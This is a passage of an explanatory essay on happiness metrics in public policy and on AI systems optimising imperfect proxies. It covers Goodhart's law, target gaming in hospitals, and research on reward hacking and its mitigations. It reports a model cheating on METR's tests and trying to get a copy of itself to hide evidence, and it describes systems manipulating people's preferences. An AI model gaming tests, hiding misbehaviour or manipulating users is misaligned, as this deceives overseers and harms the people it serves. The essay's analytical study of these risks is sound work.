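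At £13,000 each, the therapy's WELLBYs are worth £13 million and the road's £5.2 million. Both projects are then worth far more than their £1 million cost, whereas applying λ in the earlier example ruled out the road. The Treasury's price shows which projects are worth doing at all, and λ shows which to do first when there isn't enough money for them all.

British officials don't have to follow either number. *The Green Book (2026)*, the Treasury's general handbook on spending, lists justice, security and the climate alongside wellbeing as parts of a proposal's value to society. It requires officials to make a balanced judgement that takes into account benefits nobody can price and effects on different groups. They may not choose a project solely because it has the highest ratio of benefits to costs. Ministers set the objectives.

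Political interest in Britain has been uneven. Hey's *Summary of HM Treasury's Green Book* (2021) presented the Treasury's guidance as the product of twenty years of work. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing published her summary, and Frijters and colleagues had expected the centre to collect evidence on successful policies, but it closed in 2024. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). Reeves replied that the new handbook reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing. She offered a meeting with a minister but did not promise an update.

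Bhutan has pursued what it calls Gross National Happiness for much longer. Its index covers nine areas of life, including health, schooling, culture and the use of time, and draws on 33 indicators. The researchers who compile it set a sufficient level for each indicator and count a person as happy if she reaches it in about two-thirds of them, after weighting. They then calculate:

index = 1 − (share of people not yet happy × average share of indicators in which those people fall short)

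The index therefore rises when an unhappy person gains something she lacked, even if she remains below the line. About 48% of people counted as happy in the 2022 survey, up from about 41% in 2010. But the index measures something different from life satisfaction. A farmer who rates his life at 9 could count as not yet happy because he had little schooling and works long hours. Experts chose the indicators, and Frijters and colleagues hoped to avoid this by relying on people's own ratings.

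Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Commission also screened draft policies. Officials scored each draft on about twenty criteria, from 1 for a harmful effect to 4 for a beneficial one, with 3 as neutral. A draft that scored below neutral overall went back for revision. Happiness could therefore influence policy without officials having to search for the highest-scoring policy.

New Zealand's Labour government presented its first "Wellbeing Budget" in 2019, with mental health and child poverty among its priorities. A 2020 law required governments to state the wellbeing objectives behind their budgets. After the 2023 election a new coalition dropped the label, and its finance minister called the 2025 budget the "Growth Budget". The change shows that voters could still alter the government's aim.

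### Information, an aim, or the only aim

A government can use happiness data in at least three ways, and critics of happiness policy often have only one of them in mind. It can publish the data so that voters learn, for example, that people living near a ring road are unhappy, and can argue about what to do. It can also treat happiness as one aim among several, as Britain, Bhutan and New Zealand have done in different ways. Or it can make happiness the only quantity to maximise, and choose whichever policy is forecast to produce the most. An AI system with average life satisfaction as its objective would use the data in this third way.

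Frijters and colleagues come close to recommending that governments maximise happiness alone, but they keep some limits. Elected politicians set the total budget, researchers can challenge the list of effects, and the government can adopt a better measure when one appears. But for taxes and regulations, they propose simply adding up the changes in everyone's happiness. Stutzer attacks this part of their plan most directly.

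### Whether an official index could stay honest

The economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus argue in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013) that a happiness index would become unreliable once a government adopted it as its goal. One problem is that survey respondents may misreport their happiness for political reasons. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government, for example, has a reason to say she is less happy than she is, because a lower index embarrasses the government. Nobody can check her answer, so lying has no consequence for her except perhaps a bad conscience.

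In the town, if 300 of the 1,000 residents disliked the council and each took a point off their rating, the average would fall by 0.3, more than the 0.18 the park would add. The council's supporters might exaggerate in the opposite direction, and Frey and Gallus accept that nobody can predict which effect would be larger. If the same people shaded their answers by the same amount every year, the year-to-year change would still be accurate. One person's answer also barely changes the average in a national survey, so she gains little by lying. However, people vote even though a single vote has a similarly tiny effect, and some would surely enjoy using the survey to send a message.

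Governments have more to gain from cheating and more ways to do it. Frey and Gallus describe how officials could run the survey in spring, leave out prisoners, or send reminders only to people who are likely to be cheerful. They could move questions about politics to the end, since people report less happiness after thinking about politics. If all this failed, they could announce a new index that they claim is better, or invent answers. A false happiness score is much harder to expose than a false inflation rate, because outsiders can check prices. Critics were able to estimate Argentina's inflation at about 24% when the official rate was 9.7%.

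Frey and Gallus have good evidence that governments manipulate figures on debt, inflation and unemployment, but they cite no case of a government faking a happiness index. They reasonably infer from the incentives that it would happen, but the same reasoning counts against the indicators that governments would otherwise use. People also have some protection against a false index because they know how their own lives are going, even if they don't know about other people's.

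To guard against manipulation, Frey, in *Happiness and Public Policies*, would have trade unions, environmental groups and others publish their own indices, so that a government could not easily fake all of them. He prefers this to an independent statistics office because he doubts that any office can stay out of politics for long. He also thinks that academics who depend on government grants may keep quiet about manipulation. Bhutan's centre for the study of happiness published the chapter.

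Rival indices would work well enough for informing voters. They would also help a government with several aims, because it could notice when its official figure rose and the others fell. They are less help to a system with a single objective, because someone must pick one index or combine them into a new one, and that index then becomes the one worth manipulating. Such a system would also give residents a stronger reason to lie. A national index might affect an election years later, but if the town's system moved money every week in response to the answers, a tenant who understated her happiness might get her roof mended while her honest neighbour waited. Stutzer knows of no way to ask about happiness that makes honesty the respondent's best strategy. The wider problem of measures becoming targets would remain even if everyone told the truth.

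### The value of having a say

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have long objected that maximising happiness assumes a benevolent dictator, a ruler who knows what is best, wants only that, and meets no resistance. In practice, politicians want to be re-elected and officials have careers to protect. Those who side with Layard can reply that ordinary cost-benefit analysis makes similar assumptions, and that elections continue whatever formula the Treasury uses. This reply holds as long as the government treats the formula's results only as advice. If the happiness figure decided policy, the opposition would have little to say. Frey and Gallus fear that a government with a rising index could claim to have delivered what everyone wants, leaving its rivals without a convincing alternative.

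An AI has no election to win, so it might rule more benevolently than politicians do, but its builders and owners would have interests of their own. Stutzer's main objection applies even to a benevolent ruler. He thinks that maximising happiness reduces citizens to "metric stations", which report how they feel and otherwise take no part in government. People care about how a government makes decisions as well as what it decides. Economists call the satisfaction people get from a fair or participatory process procedural utility.

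The best evidence that people value having a say in decisions, apart from the results, comes from an experiment in Indonesia. The economist Benjamin Olken took 49 villages that were about to choose development projects and randomly assigned the choice either to representatives or to a direct vote by all villagers. Stutzer reports that the two methods led to much the same projects, yet the villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice, expected to benefit more from it, and were more likely to think it fair. Stutzer also cites his own work with Frey in Switzerland, where people tend to be more satisfied with life in places with more direct democracy. The link is stronger for citizens, who can vote, than for foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't. This is weaker evidence, because citizens and foreigners differ in many other ways.

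A supporter of maximisation could reply that if voting makes people more satisfied, a system that maximises satisfaction will hold votes. This is partly fair, since Frey and Stutzer's Swiss evidence is itself about life satisfaction. However, it makes the vote valuable only for the feeling it produces, whereas the villagers presumably valued the ballot because it decided something. Suppose the town's system found that residents were just as pleased with a consultation whose results it ignored. Maximising satisfaction would then give no reason to prefer a real vote, and would give a reason to avoid one if residents might choose a project with a lower score.

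The objection hardly weakens the case for using happiness data as information, since the data could give residents more to argue and vote about. It also doesn't rule out happiness as one of a government's aims, if a council can ask for the forecasts and then hold a real vote.

### Leaving people to pursue it themselves

Liberals often object that delivering happiness is not the state's business. The American Declaration of Independence includes a right to pursue happiness, and a person can pursue it without the government's help, or decide to pursue something else. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, takes an extreme position in *Yes, of course governments should target happiness*. It argues that what makes people happy is entirely personal, so governments can maximise happiness by leaving people as free as possible and intervening only when one person's pursuit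 interferes with another's.

The argument also has to assume that people left alone will succeed in pursuing happiness, and they don't always. Stutzer and Reto Odermatt found in European data that smokers who want to quit report higher life satisfaction where the law bans smoking in public places. A likely reason is that fewer people smoke in front of them. The institute itself uses satisfaction data to inform policy, even though the policy it supports is to do nothing. It cites an official finding that about 99% of British workers are satisfied with their contracts as evidence that governments should leave flexible work alone.

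Frey and Gallus hold a more moderate version of the liberal view. They want the state to secure the conditions in which people can become happy, such as the rule of law, free media, good schools, suitable jobs and a real say in politics. Bhutan's constitution similarly directs the state to promote the conditions that will enable the pursuit of Gross National Happiness. But a government may not be able to afford all of these conditions, and happiness research could help it choose between, say, a training scheme and a youth club. Frey and Gallus agree with Layard that the findings should enter political debate, and disagree with him mostly about what should happen after that.

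A government might use the same evidence in two ways, and the liberal objection is to the second. It might fund therapy because depression stops people from living as they want to, and leave them free to refuse it. Or it might do whatever raised their happiness scores, whether they wanted it or not. A religious woman may fast, give away much of her income and rise before dawn to pray, and not care whether this makes her happier. The government can weigh her happiness against her freedom to live like this if happiness is one of several aims. If happiness is the only aim, her freedom counts only as far as it affects people's happiness scores.

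### When nothing else counts

Making happiness the sole aim also raises moral questions that adding up people's wellbeing cannot settle. Stutzer asks whether a government should tax people more heavily if they adapt more easily to losing money. Suppose a council needs £1,000 from two residents who earn the same amount. Losing the money would make one miserable for years, while the other would recover within months. Taking it all from the second resident loses the fewest WELLBYs, so a system that maximised them would do that every year. Most people would think this unfair to her, and it would also encourage everyone to complain more. Similar questions arise over whether a government should use drugs or pleasant illusions to make people happier.

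A government can also go wrong by treating each effect in isolation. Unemployment hurts partly because people feel ashamed of being out of work, so a government might try to remove the shame. Stutzer warns that the shame may also push people to look for jobs, and so help to keep generous benefits affordable. Laws that protect existing jobs can make employers slower to hire, which leaves the unemployed waiting longer. A capable AI might model these connections better than a table of averages does, but it would still need good evidence about causes, and most research on happiness shows only correlations.

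When happiness is one aim among several, people can catch such mistakes before they become policy. The councillors may fund the road even though the therapy scores 600 WELLBYs higher, because a village has no other way out when the river floods. They may refuse the unequal tax even if they cannot say how many points fairness is worth. If they give an AI the average rating as its only objective, those reasons will affect its choice only if they show up in the ratings.

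## What happens when a capable system pushes hard on an imperfect measure?

Governments relied on imperfect measures long before anyone proposed using AI to govern. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how central banks tried to control inflation in the early 1970s by targeting statistics that had moved in step with it. In most cases, the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024).

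The closely related Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it tracks. For example, a school might drop music to drill pupils for a reading test, which changes its teaching as well as its score.

### Hospitals with a four-hour target

In the 2000s, ministers set targets for the English health service and harshly punished managers who missed them. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who studied the results in 2006, called this "targets with an element of terror". Reported waiting times improved a good deal. But according to Thomas and Uminsky's summary of the study, hospitals gamed the target for emergency departments. Some cancelled planned operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients queuing outside in ambulances, or put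 trolleys in corridors and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

The target could still have done some good. Moving staff into the emergency room probably shortened waits there, but people whose operations the hospital had cancelled were worse off, and the four-hour figure didn't include them.

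Bevan and Hood recognised the tricks as ones used in Soviet factories. A sensible factory director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because a big success would raise next year's target. Results also bunched just above the planners' thresholds, and managers met targets by neglecting things nobody counted.

An AI that pursues a numerical target should be compared with governments that do the same, rather than with an ideal government. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) treats AI alignment as an instance of what economists call the principal–agent problem, which can arise whenever one party acts for another and their aims differ. Citizens already have this problem with officials. Pursuing a target can also punish honest people. In several American states, teachers and principals altered pupils' test scores, and a teacher who didn't cheat could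 lose her job because her new pupils' inflated earlier scores made them seem to have got worse.

A hospital manager can think of only so many ways to game a measure, and some of her colleagues will refuse to go along with them. Software can search far more options, and embarrassment won't restrain it. But engineers can test the software on thousands of cases before they use it, which nobody can do with a manager. Whether it can be trusted depends largely on what happens to people's welfare as the search gets more thorough.

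### A city with 100 units of money

Suppose a city has 100 units of money to divide between services it measures, such as road repairs, and services it doesn't, such as visits to lonely people. If m is the money spent on measured services and u the money spent on unmeasured ones, then:

welfare = √m + √u

score = √m

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of money does less good than the one before. The city starts with 39 unused units. An AI system then raises the score as far as it can.

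| Stage | m | u | Idle | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 36 | 39 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| System spends the idle money | 64 | 36 | 0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| System takes 20 units from u | 84 | 16 | 0 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| System takes 12 more | 96 | 4 | 0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| System takes the rest | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The score rises at every stage, while welfare rises and then falls. At first, the system spends idle money on measured services, which brings welfare close to the maximum of 14.14 that a split of 50 and 50 would give. After that, the system can raise the score only by taking money from services that nobody measures.

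Most of the damage comes at the end. The last four units raise the score by 0.2 but reduce welfare by 1.8. Until u falls to about 1, residents are still better off than they were when the money lay idle. A weaker system that stopped at m = 84 would have been a success, and the city might reasonably but wrongly expect a stronger one to do better.

### How far welfare can fall

The city's loss is limited because spending can't go below zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a more general case, in which people care about several things but the system's objective mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system can't improve everything. They proved that if such a system settles into a final state, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level, as u did in the city. This happens because, as long as any resources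 remain in the omitted things, the system can raise its score by moving some to the things its objective mentions.

This need not be a disaster, since the omitted things may not matter much or may not be able to fall far. The result is much worse under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when extra amounts of a good thing are worth less and less. The second is that something the objective omits can get bad enough. A river, for example, can become more and more poisonous, whereas a neglected tennis court can't get worse than useless. If both conditions hold, the system eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level.

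One of the paper's examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community wellbeing, but give the system only two of these to maximise. Whichever two they pick, total value rises at first but eventually falls below where it started.

The theorem concerns a system that optimises a fixed objective indefinitely. It doesn't specify how long the good phase lasts. A real city might switch the system off during that phase, but it would have no reason to if it watched only the score.

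### Rare, large errors

A measure can also cover everything that matters and still sometimes be wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write this as:

M = G + ξ

G is how good an option really is, M is its measured score, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. The town in the earlier example had just over a million possible budgets. A budget might come top because it is excellent (a high G) or because its forecast is far too optimistic (a large ξ). If huge errors are more common than excellent budgets, most of the budgets at the top of the list will be there because of errors.

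The outcome therefore depends on how often large errors occur. Suppose the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.99, which most researchers would consider very high. If the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve, very large errors almost never happen. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula, the town could then pick the best-scoring option out of about 50 billion before the score stopped being informative. If the errors instead follow a power law, under which extreme values are much more common, being more selective than the top 14% may do harm. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%. Choosing safely from the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995, and the town's system is far more selective than that, since it picks one budget in a million.

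El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Even in the strong form, the harm may be only the loss of earlier gains. When true values have a ceiling and errors follow a power law, the top-scoring option ends up about as good as one picked at random. The result can be worse than a random pick if the errors are largest for the worst options. This is plausible for budgets, because a plan to abolish the ambulance service would be unlike anything in the data behind the forecasts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in an extreme case of this kind, the expected true value falls without limit.

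They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers had underestimated how addictive its content was. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true score of 56,539, but the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986. This is a toy model, but it shows that choosing the option with the highest measured score can lead to a very poor choice even when the measure correlates well with true value.

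Most of the theorems assume that errors are unrelated to how good the options are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. It finds a "benign" form of the law when values and errors both follow bell curves and the values vary more than the errors. The score becomes less and less informative about differences among the top options, but choosing a higher score still gives better results on average. The paper also constructs a case with power-law errors in which the true value falls to its minimum, and falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. So the result depends on which options the errors affect as well as on how common large errors are, and a council is unlikely to know which options its own forecasting errors affect.

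### Whether engineers can patch the problem away

One response is to treat each failure as a bug, fix the score and carry on. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this can't fully succeed. Reward hacking is the term for an AI system scoring well on its proxy in ways that fail the purpose behind it. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers fewer of them than exist, that the system responds to evaluation, and that its resources are finite. They also assume that the system behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight:

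weight on a measured dimension = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight on an unmeasured dimension = (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much people value the dimension, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ (lambda) is how far the score, rather than people's actual values, drives the system's behaviour. If λ is above 0, unmeasured dimensions get too little weight relative to measured ones. Wang and Huang prove that the system then never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into unmeasured dimensions. It puts in strictly less if effort improves every dimension in the same way, as money does in the city.

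Their result establishes that there will be some distortion, but it may be tiny. In the city, with every r and w set to 1, a system that spent all 100 units would divide them like this:

| λ | m | u | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 14.12 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |

The best possible welfare is 14.14, and a system that mostly shares people's values loses almost none of it. The word "equilibrium" in the title can make the situation sound more hopeless than the mathematics does. But the engineers would need to get λ close to 0 and know that they had.

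Wang and Huang also prove that evaluation falls behind as a system gets more tools, if most of the risk lies in how the tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of behaviour checked shrinks towards zero. Government services interact in a similar way. A new bus timetable can affect attendance at school and at hospital appointments.

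Wang and Huang label their most alarming claims as conjectures. They suspect that above some level of capability, a system would gain more by making itself harder to evaluate than by doing better work. They call this the Campbell regime, in contrast to the Goodhart regime, where the system games an evaluation but leaves it intact. If the change between regimes is sharp enough, a more capable system could, over some range of capability, leave people worse off. They give only part of a proof, and it depends on the extra assumption that evaluation gets no better, and may get worse, as systems become more capable.

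### Simulated traffic and a simulated pandemic

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained AI systems of different sizes on nine flawed objectives, then scored them on the intended objectives. The simulated tasks included managing motorway traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. In five of the nine cases, more capable systems scored higher on the flawed objective but lower on the intended one. In four of those five, the score on the intended objective dropped suddenly once the system passed a certain size.

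In one simulation, AI systems controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller systems steered their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger systems stopped their cars on the slip road and never let them join, though nothing in the smaller systems' behaviour had given warning of this. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

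The pandemic simulation used data from Austin, Texas. The system could tighten or loosen restrictions each day, and its proxy counted health and economic costs but left out political ones. Larger systems imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed clear signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted the early restrictions as a failure because the public might not accept strict rules without a visible emergency, but a public health official might call them good policy. Whether the system failed depends on how much public acceptance should count, which the researchers decided when they wrote the true objective.

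The other four objectives caused no such decline, so a flawed measure doesn't always fail when a system optimises it hard. But in most of the cases that went wrong, proxy and true scores were still positively correlated, so a good correlation did not guarantee safety. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compared each system with a trusted one and flagged unusual behaviour. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

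Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later defined this pattern in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true objective under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. High average speed, for instance, goes with short journeys as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimises the proxy and does worse on the true objective than the base policy did. They found reward hacking in traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, and in the training of language models.

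Language models are often trained on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to raise the predicted score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how this reduces many qualities to one number, so that a valid proof and a convincing fake can receive the same score. Long-winded answers and flattery are common results. A model with access to tools may even rewrite the tests meant to check its work.

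### A test score that depends on what counts as cheating

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports results as a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't mean that the model works for that long.

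GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or breaks a task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The estimate of the model's ability depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

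| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and cheating is only one reason. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR also says that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

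These were software tasks, and a model that cheats on them might not cheat when it plans a budget. The case still matters to a council, which would probably rely on test results to choose a system. If the testers had missed the cheating, they would have overestimated the model's time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

METR was somewhat reassured that much of the misbehaviour was obvious, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better, just as a higher satisfaction score could mean that people are more satisfied or only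 that the system has learned to raise the score.

### More indicators, and floors beneath them

As a remedy, Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures, because it is harder to game them all at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring.

Adding services to the score can help a lot. Suppose the city has 100 units to spend on four services instead of two, and each service adds the square root of what it receives to welfare. A system that scores only one service produces a welfare of 10. With two in the score it produces 14.1, with three 17.3 and with all four 20. However, any service still missing from the score receives nothing, which could be tolerable if that service is street flowers but fatal if it is the water supply.

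People who read a set of measures side by side can also notice when one of them looks odd. An optimising system usually needs a single score, but Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing the measures to one. Majka and El-Mhamdi think combining several proxies might cancel out some of their errors, but leave this for future work. Combining proxies is unlikely to help if they share the same flaw, as they might if they all came from one questionnaire that the unhappiest residents did not return.

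Alternatively, the council could set limits that the system may not cross. If it forbids cutting unmeasured services below 36 units, the system stops at a welfare of 14. Rights, such as a ban on evicting tenants, can work similarly. A floor also requires less information than an objective, since the council only has to check whether a service is above it, not decide how much each extra unit is worth.

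But somebody has to think of the floor in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints only move the difficulty from designing the objective to designing the constraints. A system that pushes hard also tends to stop exactly at the floor, much as Soviet factories delivered just enough to meet the plan. If the council sets the floor at 4 units because it seems safely low, the system will leave 4 units, and welfare will be 11.8.

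Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered a stricter rule, under which the system must leave everything outside its objective unchanged. In their model, this guarantees that a higher score means higher welfare, provided the score correctly reflects the value of what it measures. They expect the rule to remain difficult to follow in practice, since the system would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down. The rule also preserves bad conditions as well as good ones. It would stop the city from closing a lonely person's day centre, but also from expanding one that was too small.

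### Searching less hard

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for reducing the danger of a bad objective by limiting how hard a system optimises it. One is the quantilizer, which the computer scientist Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the options that a sensible person might have chosen, instead of taking the option with the highest score.

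Suppose one in every 10,000 budgets that councillors might plausibly draft would be disastrous, and those budgets get the highest forecast scores. A system that maximises the score will choose a disaster every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 1% will choose one at most 1% of the time, because disasters make up no more than a hundredth of that group. In return, the town gives up some of the benefit of a thorough search. Thomas and Uminsky note that the method also depends on how well people understand what a safe set of ordinary options looks like. A 1% chance of disaster might still be too high for a decision the council makes every week.

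Laidlaw and colleagues would let the system optimise but penalise it for straying from the base policy:

adjusted score = proxy score − penalty × distance from base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a suitable penalty for unusual behaviour sets a lower limit on how much the true objective improves, and that the penalty can be smaller when the proxy is better. Developers of language models already do something similar, but they usually penalise unusual choices at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising the unusual situations that those choices lead to. A car that brakes slightly more often than a normal driver may look almost normal at each moment, yet end up stationary on a slip road. In all the environments they tested, penalising unusual situations gave better results on the true objective than penalising unusual choices.

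For a government, the natural base policy is its current one. The method then sensibly guards against wild departures, but it also favours the status quo. In the town, the 100 poorer residents live in damp homes under the existing policy, and the penalty would make it harder to help them quickly. The more the council distrusts its measure, the larger the penalty has to be, and the less the council gains from using an AI.

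### Changing the measure as things change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put much of their hope in revising the objective at regular intervals. At the start, an extra unit of the city's money does slightly more good in the measured services, so the score for those services is a good guide. Once m passes 36, the next unit would do more good in the other services. If the council could measure those services too, and alternated the target between the two groups while idle money remained, it could reach the best split of 50 and 50.

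Their guarantee relies on several assumptions. People must be able to see the true state of the world and know what matters most at the moment. The system must not waste resources, because a system that might do great damage for a tiny gain in score is safe only if people switch it off immediately. It must not interfere with their ability to change its objective, though Wang and Huang's conjecture gives some reason to fear that it will. It must also not change the world faster than people can react. The town violates this last assumption if it moves money every week and surveys its residents once a year.

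Revising the measure can also go wrong gradually. Wang and colleagues describe how AI models and the systems that evaluate them adapt to one another during training and can settle into shared blind spots. Something similar could happen in a town hall if the people who revise the score learn about the town mainly from the system's reports. A government could also change the measure deliberately to hide a bad result, as critics of official happiness indices have warned.

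Whoever revises the measure therefore needs information from other sources. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining numbers with people's own accounts, and involving the people the system affects most. The city's score would never show that the visits to lonely people had stopped. A neighbour could tell the council the same week, if the council still had someone whose job was to listen and who had the power to change the target.

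## Would an AI told to make people happy improve their lives or change the people?

Even with a perfect measure of happiness, the town's council could not be sure that an AI system would raise it by improving people's lives. Happiness depends on what people want and expect as well as on what they have, and a capable system might find it easier to change what people want than to improve their homes.

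### Three ways to raise a score

The system could raise the town's average in three ways. It could improve people's circumstances, for example by mending the roofs of the 100 residents who rate their lives at 4. It could change their answers without changing how they feel, perhaps by having a housing officer stand at the door while tenants fill in the questionnaire. Or it could change the residents themselves so that they feel happier in the same damp homes. A perfect measure of happiness would rule out only the second method, because in the third the residents really would feel happier.

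Some invented prices show why a system might change people rather than improve their lives. Suppose the repairs cost £150,000 and raise the 100 residents' ratings by 1.5 points each, or £1,000 a point. An app that chats with them every evening and gradually persuades them that everyone has damp costs £20,000 and raises their ratings by 1 point each, or £200 a point. A system that buys happiness as cheaply as possible would start with the app. Once the residents no longer minded the damp, the repairs might raise their ratings by only 0.5 points each, or £3,000 a point, so the system might never pay for them, even though the mould would still be bad for the residents' lungs.

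Changing people isn't always wrong. Therapy can make a patient feel better about circumstances that haven't changed, and schools change what children want. But a patient usually asks for therapy, knows what it is for and can stop. The happiness score doesn't include any of this, so a gain from therapy counts the same as an equal gain from the app.

### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that people want more than happiness. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Electrodes in the brain would make a person floating in its tank feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

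If he was right, this counts against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that it counts equally against any theory on which only mental states can make a life go better. But even if most people prefer reality, that doesn't prove reality is good for them. A more careful argument is that the value of reality best explains the preference, and experiments can test this by looking for other explanations.

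Alternatively, people may just prefer to keep the life they have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave. He told some of them nothing about their real lives, and told others that in reality they were prisoners or rich artists, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested students on Nozick's version and on one about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine but had nearly all his best experiences there. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) tested an online sample and told some participants that their friends and family had already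 plugged in.

| Situation | Chose reality | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a place in the machine | 84% | Weijers |
| In the machine, real life unknown | 54% | De Brigard |
| In the machine, really a prisoner | 13% | De Brigard |
| In the machine, really a rich artist in Monaco | 50% | De Brigard |
| Boris, happier in the machine | about 45% | Weijers |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 90% | Rowland |
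| Offered a place, online sample | 58% | Weijers |
| The same, with friends and family already plugged in | 32% | Weijers |

De Brigard, who restated his case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), thinks status quo bias explains much of the resistance to the machine, but his groups were small, with at most 24 students each. People also tend to break the rules of the thought experiment. In Weijers's test of Nozick's version, about a third of the people who chose reality gave reasons such as a fear that the machine would break down, although they were supposed to assume it worked.

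Rowland replied that people can value reality and still think that a lot of extra pleasure outweighs it. This would explain why Boris's machine was popular when it made him happier and unpopular when it didn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. He had anticipated this objection, noting that only one of the 73 people who chose reality explained the choice in a way that suggested indifference. But people give up nothing by choosing reality in his version, so even someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that reality matters should choose it. The 90% is therefore better evidence that people give reality some weight than that they give it a lot.

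An AI system is more likely to change people's moods than to put them in experience machines. When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill in *Nozick's experience machine*, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill leaves people in the real world but makes their feelings a poor guide to it, much as the damp app does. So people may object less, or not at all, to interventions milder than the machine.

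De Brigard's results suggest that many people would stay in an artificial life once they were used to it. This should worry a council, because if a system moved people into a pleasant illusion before asking them, their approval would be weak evidence that it had done them any good.

### Learning to want less

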